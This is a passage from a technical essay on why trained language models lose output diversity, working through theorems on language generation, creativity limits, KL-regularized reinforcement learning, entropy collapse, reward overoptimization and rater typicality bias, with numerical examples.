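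Kleinberg and Wei built a generator that is always valid from some step on and has a lower density of at least one eighth on every list. Later that year, they raised the guarantee to one half, the best possible, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

The limit of one half arises because the adversary can reveal about half the strings before the generator gets to them, and the generator gets no credit for repeating them. Even a generator that had the true language from the start could not guarantee more. By this measure, having to learn the language from examples does not lower the best possible guarantee.

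In the whole-number example, a simple rule is enough to reach one half. Whenever the adversary reveals a new number that isn't a power of two, the generator takes a risk and outputs the smallest non-power of two that neither player has used. Otherwise it outputs an unused power of two. If the true language is Up-to-9, the adversary has only five such numbers to reveal (3, 5, 6, 7 and 9), so the generator makes at most five errors. If the true language is Everything, the generator can keep taking risks, and it outputs about one new number for each one the adversary reveals. Kleinberg and Wei found a method that works for every list.

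They also let the adversary permanently leave out part of the language, since training data are always incomplete. The generator can still guarantee half the density of the strings the adversary reveals, so if those have a density of 40%, it can guarantee 20%. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) achieves the same guarantee with a simpler algorithm.

Density counts everything a generator outputs over an endless game, so a generator can score one half and still be narrow at any particular step. In their first paper, Kleinberg and Wei studied generators that must name a candidate language at each step and eventually name only subsets of the true one. On some lists, the named languages have to keep switching between dense and very sparse. The language named at a single step may be the better comparison for a commercial chatbot, because a company releases a model as it stands at one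 point in its training.

### Deadlines and a few errors

Density also doesn't measure how long each string takes to appear. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds a deadline for each string. It ranks strings with simpler or more plausible ones first, and counts a string only if the generator outputs it by a step that depends on its rank. The table gives the share of the language that a generator can guarantee with these deadlines.

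| Errors allowed | Deadline for the string of rank *i* | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| None after some step | None | 1/2 |
| None after some step | Any | 0 |
| A share that shrinks to zero | Proportional to *i* | 0 |
| A share that shrinks to zero | Grows faster than *i*, such as *i*² | 1/2 |

The proof uses a chain of nested languages like the one in the example. Under the rule above, the generator takes a risk only when the adversary reveals an ordinary number. The adversary can delay that for as long as it likes, so the generator outputs its numbers too late. No generator that must eventually stop making errors can avoid this, because the true language might be one of the thin ones.

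If errors only have to become rare, the generator can also take risks on a schedule, for example at steps 1, 4, 9 and 16. By step 10,000 it has taken 100 scheduled risks, which make up at most 1% of its outputs, a share that keeps falling. It has also worked through roughly the first 100 ordinary numbers, which meets a deadline of about *i*². A deadline of 3*i* would require risks at about a third of all steps, so errors would never become rare. Ganju and colleagues prove that the error rate cannot fall much faster than the schedule requires. For a deadline of *i*², that rate is one over the square root of the number of steps.

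These results support a modest version of the view that the trade-off is unavoidable. Requiring zero errors has a major drawback when time matters, but allowing a small, shrinking error rate removes most of it. Ganju and colleagues call the prediction of inevitable collapse "increasingly out of step with empirical reality".

### Novelty against usefulness

The generation game treats all valid strings as equally good, but creativity research defines a creative product as both novel and of high quality. *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019), by the information theorist Lav Varshney, is a study of the limits of combinatorial creativity, which makes new things by combining familiar ones.

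Varshney measures novelty by Bayesian surprise, which is how much a new item changes the distribution of what already exists. Suppose a cookbook contains five soups and five stews. Adding a recipe of an entirely new kind changes the shares from 50% each to about 45% soups, 45% stews and 9% the new kind. The recipe's surprise is the relative entropy from the old distribution to the new one, which is the natural logarithm of 1.1, or 0.095 nats. Another soup would score 0.004. In a cookbook of a thousand recipes, a recipe of an entirely new kind would score only 0.001.

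The resulting limit resembles the classic information theory limit on how much information a channel can carry for a given budget. In Varshney's version, the limit depends directly on how mature the field is. *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI* (Varshney and Varshney, 2023) states that, on average, "higher quality implies lower novelty and vice versa." It adds that constraints on the output, including safety rules, shrink the region of achievable results. By this reasoning, a developer who rules out more kinds of answers will get less novel ones even if the training has no flaw.

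The theorem describes averages, so a single recipe can still be both new and excellent. It applies equally to people. Varshney's project at the University of Illinois concerns the limits of any creative system, "whether human, machine, or hybrid". The theorem gives the position of a frontier but doesn't show whether a particular model has reached it. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) cites the theorem to explain a negative correlation between ratings of originality and usefulness, but a model well below the frontier could show the same correlation.

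David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, makes a stronger claim about language models alone. He argues that their creativity can never exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that they cannot reach professional standards under current designs (University of South Australia, 2025). *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* (Dolan, 2025) describes the calculation. Cropley defines creativity as effectiveness times novelty. "Mat" is an effective but expected way to finish "The cat sat on the", while "red wrench" would be novel but makes no sense. Cropley therefore sets novelty equal to one minus effectiveness. An effectiveness of 0.9 gives a creativity of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the product peaks at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which Cropley places at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional work.

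The ceiling follows entirely from the assumption that novelty is one minus effectiveness. If novelty were one minus the square of effectiveness, the ceiling would be about 0.38 for the same language models. Dolan notes that Cropley's formula is a linear approximation and that the analysis assumes simple sampling methods.

The assumption also treats a word's probability as a measure of how well it fits. If 20 words would all finish the sentence perfectly and a model gives each of them 5%, each would have an effectiveness of only 0.05. Human judgements do not support the assumption either. In the phone-menu experiment by Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, the most predictable text was often bad. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) also finds that perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is, reflects fluency more than novelty.

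Novelty is also a property of whole works more than of single words. If a model writes 20 words, each with a probability of 50%, every word is fairly predictable, but the probability of the whole passage is about one in a million. Similarly, an original plot can consist entirely of ordinary sentences.

*Calibrated Surprise* (2026) distinguishes how likely a passage is with no knowledge of the story from how likely it is given everything the story requires, two probabilities that Cropley's formula merges. Suppose a thousand last lines are equally likely in general, but only two suit a particular poem. Each of the two is very surprising out of context but has a probability of one half in context. The paper measures creative quality by how much the context reduces uncertainty, which here is ln 1000 − ln 2, or about 6.2 nats. Its computational test covers only 20 pairs of texts, but the distinction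 alone undermines Cropley's formula, because it allows a line to be highly novel and also fit perfectly.

Other researchers multiply novelty by quality without arriving at a ceiling. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) uses the same product but scores quality separately for each task, so a novel answer can also get the top quality score. In *Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024) prove that AI can match human creativity if it properly fits the data that human creators produce. This condition is demanding, and they do not prove that any model meets it. But predicting one token at a time is no obstacle in principle, because the probability of any text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a perfect next-token model of a great novelist would write as that novelist does.

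A trade-off can also arise when a single step must both generate ideas and select the good ones. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026), a paper on AI systems that propose research ideas, proves under its own assumptions that giving a model more information about a task cannot raise the expected originality of its proposals. It proposes withholding some of that information while the model generates ideas, then selecting the good ones afterwards. Even if this limit holds for each proposal, a system that generates many and then selects among them can produce a better result.

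### From worst cases to trained models

Theorems about the generation game concern the worst case over all languages on a list, after an unspecified number of steps. Real models learn from text with strong statistical regularities, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that practical methods do and should exploit them. Even if a worst-case result shows that no method can guarantee success on every language, success may still be common on the text people actually write.

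The definition of breadth is also far from how people use models. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so its range includes every string unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. Under the definition of Kalavasis and colleagues, it therefore has full breadth and is never consistent, whether it writes nonsense in half its answers or in one in a trillion. A model that names a river in 80% of its metaphors for time would also have full breadth under this definition. The researchers list as an open problem how much of a language a generator must miss if it is allowed a given error rate.

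A theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which Kalavasis and colleagues summarise, relates a model's errors to its calibration. A model is calibrated, roughly, if strings to which it gives a certain probability occur about that often in reality. Under some assumptions about the data, a model's rate of invalid statements is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and a term that shrinks as the data grow. If 20% of the facts in a very large dataset appear once, a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at least about 20% of the time. To make fewer errors, it must depart from calibration, for instance by avoiding rare facts. This is good evidence that, for rare facts, reliable answers require giving up some variety.

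The theorems are much weaker evidence about jokes, metaphors and city names. In them, a generator's range of outputs narrows because it cannot determine which strings are valid, but a chatbot can recognize "time is a thief" as a valid metaphor. Three leading models in *NoveltyBench* gave valid alternatives when asked for a different answer, so uncertainty about validity does not explain why they kept giving the same answer first.

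## The view that the training objective causes the loss

If a chatbot knows several good answers but keeps giving the same one, the cause may be the objective that developers optimise during post-training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They calculate which answers a model would give if reinforcement learning worked perfectly, with good data and unlimited computing power. They conclude that, under common settings, the model would often give only one kind of answer.

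### What perfect training would produce

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Suppose the reference model tells the first of the four jokes 40% of the time and the trained model always tells it. The divergence is then ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. With β at 0.1, the change increases this objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.092.

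At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another no longer helps. For that to hold, the reward minus β times the logarithm of the growth in probability must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the formula

optimal probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β),

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the results still have to add up to one. GX-Chen and colleagues take the formula from earlier work, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it again. Perfect training therefore reweights the answers of the reference model, and a smaller β makes the reward count for more.

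The four jokes have reference shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% and ratings of 8, 8, 6 and 2. The optimal shares are about 51, 39, 9 and 1% when β is 2, and about 57, 43, 0 and 0% when β is 0.1. The two top-rated jokes keep their original ratio of four to three because they have the same rating.

Now suppose the second joke has a rating of 7.9. With β at 0.1, the two best jokes have probabilities of 78% and 22%. With β at 0.01, the first joke becomes about 29,000 times as likely as the second, so listeners almost always hear the first joke even though the ratings differ by only a tenth of a point.

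GX-Chen and colleagues write this as a rule for any two answers. At the optimum, the logarithm of the answers' probability ratio equals the logarithm of their ratio in the reference model plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the reference model assigns two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. With a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, the answer with the higher reward becomes e^100 times as likely as the other, a ratio the paper gives as 2.6 × 10^43.

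*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The exponential is never zero, so every answer that the reference model can give keeps some probability. This is true, but the probability can be too small to matter to anyone sampling answers. If a billion people had each drawn one answer every second since the Big Bang, their total of about 4 × 10^26 answers would still be far too few to expect the worse answer even once.

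### A narrow range of useful penalties

A stronger penalty preserves variety, but it also preserves the reference model's preferences. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two good answers. The first has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 in the reference model. The second has a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95, which makes it about 6.7 times rarer. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log probability, 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.132.

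| β | Ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | The first answer is 4.1 times as likely |
| 0.15 | The first answer is 1.3 times as likely |
| 0.132 | Equally likely |
| 0.1 | The second answer is 1.8 times as likely |
| 0.01 | The second answer is about 11 billion times as likely |

To get both answers, a developer would have to set β close to 0.132 without knowing any of these numbers in advance. With more than two good answers, each pair generally has its own balancing point, so a single β may not work for all of them. A large β also leaves more probability on bad answers.

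Many researchers blame the direction of the penalty instead. The divergence described above is the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's answers. Under it, dropping the joke that the reference model tells 10% of the time adds only about 0.1 nats to the penalty. The forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so dropping any of them makes the penalty infinite. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse of reasoning models to the reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the optimum under either penalty can be varied or narrow, depending on β, the rewards and the reference model. Under both penalties, two answers that earn the same reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model.

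### When every correct answer earns the same

In RLVR, a correct answer normally earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so any two correct answers earn the same reward. The ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is therefore the same as in the reference model, whatever the penalty weight β. For example, a correct proof that the reference model writes 15 times less often than another stays 15 times rarer.

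This result is milder than the paper's title suggests. GX-Chen and colleagues count an optimum as diverse only if all the high-reward answers have high probability, so training that keeps a lopsided mix fails their standard even though it removes no variety among the correct answers. If the reference model spread its probability widely over the correct answers, the optimum would too.

Their own experiment showed a greater loss of variety than the formula predicts. They asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Because both numbers earned the same reward, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed the same at the optimum. But across several values of β and several random starts, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with a model that gave only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model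 had preferred before training, and any run that settled on 2 reversed that preference. The experiment is good evidence that standard training can remove harmless variety, but something besides the optimum must have contributed.

### A corrected reward

GX-Chen and colleagues use their rule to design Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), a reward whose optimal policy gives varied answers. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and answers below it keep their ordinary reward. The anchor is the good answer in the batch with the highest probability under the reference model. Every good answer receives the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of how many times less likely it is than the anchor under the reference model. This bonus exactly cancels the effect of the reference model's unequal probabilities for good answers.

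With β at 0.1 and a threshold of 8, the second joke gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.03 points, which moves the optimum from 57% and 43% to an even split. Choosing the threshold takes judgement, because the method ignores differences in quality above it. A threshold of 6 would give the three best jokes a third each, with an average rating of 7.3. The best mix with the same effective number of jokes averages 7.6.

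In the 1-or-2 experiment, many MARA runs ended with nearly even shares and were as accurate as the ordinary runs. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model. They compared MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, which score each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. They then drew ten answers per prompt on *NoveltyBench* questions and scored the answers with a different reward model.

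| Model | Training reward | Held-out reward | Variety in wording | Variety in meaning | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.94 | 1.166 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

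MARA did best on held-out reward, variety of wording and distinct answers, but not on variety of meaning, measured with embeddings. On that measure, the forward version only matched GRPO, the reverse version scored lowest, and the untrained starting model beat every trained one. The forward version's lead over RLOO is about twice the standard error on both held-out reward (standard error about 0.1) and distinct answers (about 0.25), so it is encouraging but not conclusive.

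In this test, the standard algorithms GRPO and RLOO reduced the number of distinct answers by only about 0.1, well within the error, and increased variety in wording. The test is therefore better evidence on whether MARA helps than on whether the ordinary objective causes the loss.

MARA also gave modest gains in drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules and a simulation scores them. In one task, it found 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules within 10,000 evaluations, compared with 6,569 for an established method. MARA's molecules were no more varied in structure.

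### Training without a penalty

Some developers leave the KL penalty out of RLVR, arguing that it holds back long chains of reasoning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the objective then gives the same score to any mix of correct answers. A model that always gives the same correct proof scores 1, and so does a model that gives fifty correct proofs equally often. The objective therefore does nothing to protect variety, but it doesn't rule it out either, since it has infinitely many optima. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is too strong in stating that every optimum puts all its probability on a single answer.

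Dymetman proves that even a tiny penalty breaks the tie. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed. Sampling from the base model and discarding every answer that fails the check gives the same distribution. Among perfectly accurate models, the filtered model diverges least from the base model, by 0.69 nats if the base model is right half the time and 2.3 nats if it is right a tenth of the time.

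In theory, RLVR with a small penalty should remove errors and preserve the remaining variety. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) contrasts this optimum with the collapse that researchers observe in practice. The explanation for the difference must lie in how models learn or what they can represent.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses the learning steps in an idealised model. The size of the update to an answer is its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the model's average. Among answers with the same positive advantage, those the model already gives more often therefore gain faster.

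Suppose a model gives the correct answer A 30% of the time, the equally correct answer B 20%, and a wrong answer 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. The update is 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B. If training follows this equation, A's share of the correct answers grows from 60% to about 69% when the model is right 90% of the time, and to about 82% when it is right 99% of the time. After that the gap widens more and more slowly, because correct answers have almost no advantage once wrong ones are rare.

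Sinha and colleagues tested this view in a grid with four equally good peaks. GRPO settled mostly on one peak, even with an entropy bonus. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the sampled group, the model covered all four. Their further claim that KL penalties cannot change the underlying dynamics goes too far, because a KL penalty changes the objective, and its pull towards the reference model opposes the drift towards one outcome.

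Dymetman adds that models are limited in what they can represent. A language model can learn one correct answer by making each token of that answer likely in turn. Matching the filtered model is much harder, because the probabilities must fit together at every branching point. Dymetman trained a toy model on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its last token equals its first, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. But the toy model predicts each token from only the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it predicts the last.

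As Dymetman lowered β, accuracy rose to nearly 100% and entropy fell from about 3.1 to 0.04 nats. The effective number of sequences fell from about 22 to one, whereas the filtered model would have kept about seven. At β = 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 together made up 97% of the output, and at β = 0.1, 000 alone made up 97%.

Part of this loss is a real trade-off for such a limited model. The toy model that best covers the filtered distribution, by one standard measure, is right only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model at 35%. But the last step, from three sequences to one, happened because gradient ascent got stuck below the frontier. The toy model could produce all three without any errors, and Dymetman's own tie-breaking rule scores that mix higher than 000 alone because it is closer to the base model. Dymetman also found that a toy model able to represent the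 filtered distribution collapsed when β was very small, and that starting it from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

The direction of the KL therefore matters only when a language model can't match its target exactly. When it can, both directions have the same optimum, as GX-Chen and colleagues say. Otherwise, the reverse KL favours a few safe answers, and Dymetman expects that a forward KL aimed at the filtered model would reward covering the range of that model's answers.

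### Entropy spent on accuracy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how fast this happens in real models. They trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities fell sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off.

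One equation fitted the relation in all the runs: accuracy = b − a × exp(entropy), where a and b depend on the model and the data. The exponential of entropy is the effective number of next tokens, so accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time that number falls by one. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.8, accuracy is about 31% at an entropy of 0.5 and about 47% at 0.1. It reaches its maximum of 50% at zero entropy.

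The fitted curve describes the standard algorithm, not the best achievable result, since the same researchers got results above it. They had shown that entropy falls when the tokens a model already favours have an above-average advantage, and rises when rare tokens do, so they limited the updates on the tokens that contributed most to the fall. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, one version of the method kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO did at its plateau. The average score over seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

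Higher entropy isn't always better, though. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that mathematical accuracy fell both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical training runs, reports that the token-limiting method slowed collapse but didn't always prevent it, and that in some runs low entropy came with useful sharpening. Token entropy is also only a rough measure of variety, because it counts paraphrases as different outputs.

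### When the reward is wrong

The discussion so far applies to an accurate reward. In preference tuning, the reward comes from a reward model, and the exponential in the optimum magnifies that model's errors along with its correct judgements. An error of 0.1 between two equally good answers has the same effect as a real difference of 0.1. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models agree less with people on answers of similar quality, which is where such errors reduce variety most. If the errors favour familiar text because the raters did, the tuned model will shift towards familiar text as it loses variety.

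Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a language model is optimised against a learned reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept improving, but the gold score rose and then fell.

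They also tested best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed the formula d × (p − q × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and p and q are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = p/2q and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The curve, fitted on values of *n* up to 1,000, also held in a later test at 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. A KL penalty did not improve the best gold score at a given distance and acted much like stopping early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

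The models in this experiment belong to the GPT-3 generation, and the gold score measured quality, not variety. The chat results of GX-Chen and colleagues are more recent but weaker evidence of the same problem. RLOO reached the highest training reward, 15.56, but its held-out reward of 1.280 was the lowest among the trained models. MARA had a slightly lower training reward than RLOO and a higher held-out reward. RLOO's held-out reward was still above the starting model's, so these runs had not reached the point where quality falls back to its starting level.

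Rewards that a program can check avoid the errors of a reward model, but a right-or-wrong reward doesn't score calibration or variety, so training can lose both while the reward improves. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence, calculated from its own token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise finds that a more severe collapse of entropy goes with worse calibration. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the standard measurements taken during training also leave out variety.

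### Does real training get that far?

A natural objection is that these formulas describe the optimum, but developers stop training before a model reaches it. They train for a limited number of steps, and nobody continues until one answer is 10^43 times as likely as another.

Even if training covered only a tenth of the distance to the optimum, measured in log probability, it would make the better answer e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues also tested whether a more varied optimum helps when training stops early. In the 1-or-2 task, the difference between MARA and ordinary training appeared within 500 steps.

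Training would also have to stop very early to preserve most of the entropy. In the runs by Cui and colleagues, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%. Stopping in time to avoid most of the fall in entropy would have meant giving up most of the gain in accuracy.

This reply supports the claim that standard training narrows models, but not the claim that the optimum is the reason. Cui and colleagues used no KL penalty, and in the 1-or-2 task the optimum was no narrower than the reference model. The formula also doesn't explain why a stronger penalty reduced variety in the summaries that Kirk and colleagues studied. It is most convincing for preference tuning with a small β, where small gaps in reward produce very large gaps in probability. For RLVR, the order and size of the learning steps seem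 to matter more.

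## The view that human preferences and narrow examples cause the loss

Under the formula for perfect training, two answers that earn the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. This protects variety only if equally good answers earn the same reward. In preference tuning, the reward ultimately comes from people, who may prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning can also be narrow. On this view, the loss of variety comes from the data, and better optimisation would only reproduce the narrowness more faithfully.

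### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who rate answers have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text among equally good answers. They cite older psychology findings that people come to like things they have seen often, tend to believe statements that are easy to read, and examine information less critically when it fits their expectations.

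They model the bias by splitting the learned reward into two parts:

reward = true usefulness + α × ln(probability under a base model).

The weight α measures how strongly raters favour typical text, meaning text to which the base model assigns high probability. If α is zero, they have no such bias.

This reward goes into the formula for the optimum, reference probability × exp(reward / β), with the base model as the reference model. Dividing α × ln(probability) by β and taking the exponential gives the probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the reference probability adds one to that power, so

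optimal probability ∝ (reference probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is the same, so only the power γ changes their relative shares. Suppose the four jokes, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, are equally good. With γ = 3, training cubes the shares to 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. Dividing by their sum of 0.1 gives 64, 27, 8 and 1%, and the effective number of jokes falls from 3.6 to 2.4. The value of 3 is only an illustration, but α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, for example, would produce it. The effect is the same as setting the temperature to one third, except that training has built it into the model.

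This explanation attributes the loss to the raters' preferences rather than the training objective. With unbiased raters, perfect training would keep the ratio of the first two jokes at four to three. A γ of 3 changes that ratio to 64 to 27, even when the optimiser and the reward model work correctly. A perfect reward model, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues use the term, predicts the raters' judgements without error, so it also reproduces their preference for the familiar. A developer who accepts this explanation has to change the ratings or correct the reward for typicality.

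The two explanations are still hard to separate, because γ depends on β. A weak bias combined with a very small penalty can narrow a model as much as a strong bias combined with a larger penalty. Typicality bias also can't explain narrowing when nobody rates the answers. The models Cui and colleagues trained on mathematics and code lost most of their entropy even though a program computed the reward.

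### The HelpSteer test

To check whether α is above zero, Zhang, Yu and colleagues needed answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall appeal. They used HelpSteer, a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected at Nvidia. A model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts, and about 200 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

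Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log probability per token under a base model, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α, the strength of this tendency, at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer more typical than its rival by one standard deviation got the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time instead of 50%. The estimates fell only a little, to 0.46 and 0.49, when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

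Annotators rated more predictable answers as more helpful, and correctness doesn't explain this, because the answers in each pair were equally correct. It is much less clear that they preferred these answers because they were familiar, since familiar text may also be clearer. The answers in a pair could still differ in coherence, which HelpSteer rates by consistency and clarity, and Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 between coherence and helpfulness. When Wang and colleagues needed an automatic measure of coherence for their own models, they used low perplexity under a base model. Low perplexity means a high average log probability, which is what the test used to measure how typical an answer was.

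The test could be repeated without new ratings on pairs that also match on coherence. If α dropped to near zero, most of the apparent bias would probably be a legitimate preference for clarity. This would not be conclusive, because raters who prefer familiar text might also rate it as more coherent.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) provides direct evidence that improbable text is often worse. The two researchers tried to build pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, using Zephyr, a tuned model with 7 billion parameters. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. In one of the incoherent stories, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. The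 researchers thought the more predictable story was better in six of the eight pairs, and also more creative in six. Eight pairs and two readers are few, and half of the pairs were extreme by design. But the difficulty is general, because a rater who marks down improbable text may be marking down contradictions.

HelpSteer also provides little evidence about jokes and stories, where a preference for expected answers would do the most damage. This is because Wang and colleagues deliberately included many prompts that ask for rewriting, summarising, classifying or extracting from a supplied text, and the expected answer to such prompts is often the right one.

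The test also differs from the formula in using the average per token rather than the probability of the whole answer. HelpSteer answers average about 500 characters, or somewhat over 100 tokens. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, γ is then only about 1.06, which would hardly narrow the outputs. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, γ is 6.7, and the most common of the four jokes would take about 87% of the probability. The measured bias is thus too weak to cause much collapse unless the penalty is also very weak.

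The formula also assumes that the reward keeps rising with probability. The phone-menu experiment by Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues contradicts this for the most probable text, which tends to be repetitive. But 99.5% of the samples they drew from GPT-2 for one prompt stayed below the probability at which quality starts to fall, so the assumption is reasonable for text that models ordinarily produce. It would fail if training pushed answers far into the repetitive range, where raters would start to object.

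In a broader check on four preference datasets, Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how often each of five base models gives the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. They found rates of about 52 to 62%, compared with 50% expected by chance, and interpret this as evidence that typicality bias is pervasive. But they did not match the pairs for quality, and a base model trained on human writing should give somewhat more probability to good answers than to bad ones even if raters have no bias. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

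Developers now often use models as judges, so a similar bias could build up without people. Tuning might make a model write predictably and also favour predictable writing when it judges, and its judgments could then pass that preference on to the next model. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested for this in OLMo 2 and Zephyr, two open model families, by having every stage from base model to final version judge 200 pairs of stories. The stories became more predictable with training, but when the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. Growth of more than about 5 points is unlikely even for the pairs that differed most. The result covers only small models, and training did make some judges favour longer stories more.

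### When tastes differ

Typicality bias is a preference that raters share. Raters also disagree, as Jiang and colleagues found, and training can produce a model that reflects only one of their conflicting preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse.

They start with a question on which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. An accurate reward model gives the first answer a slightly higher reward. Training that only maximises the reward then produces a model that always gives the first answer, so 49% of the raters never see the answer they preferred.

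A KL penalty softens this. Reward models usually treat the gap between two rewards as the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other, so a 60 to 40 split corresponds to a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At the optimum, the trained model's odds of giving one answer rather than the other equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that common settings of β therefore raise the raters' preferences to the 10th or even the 100th power. The table shows how often the trained model would give the first of two answers when the reference model gives both equally often.

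| Raters who prefer the first answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With β at 1, the trained model matches the raters exactly only if the reference model is neutral. Suppose 60% of people prefer a suggestion of tea to one of coffee, but the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. At the optimum, coffee gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and tea gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the trained model suggests coffee 86% of the time. It goes against the majority even though the reward correctly represents people's preferences. If the reference model never suggests tea, the trained model won't either, however many people prefer it.

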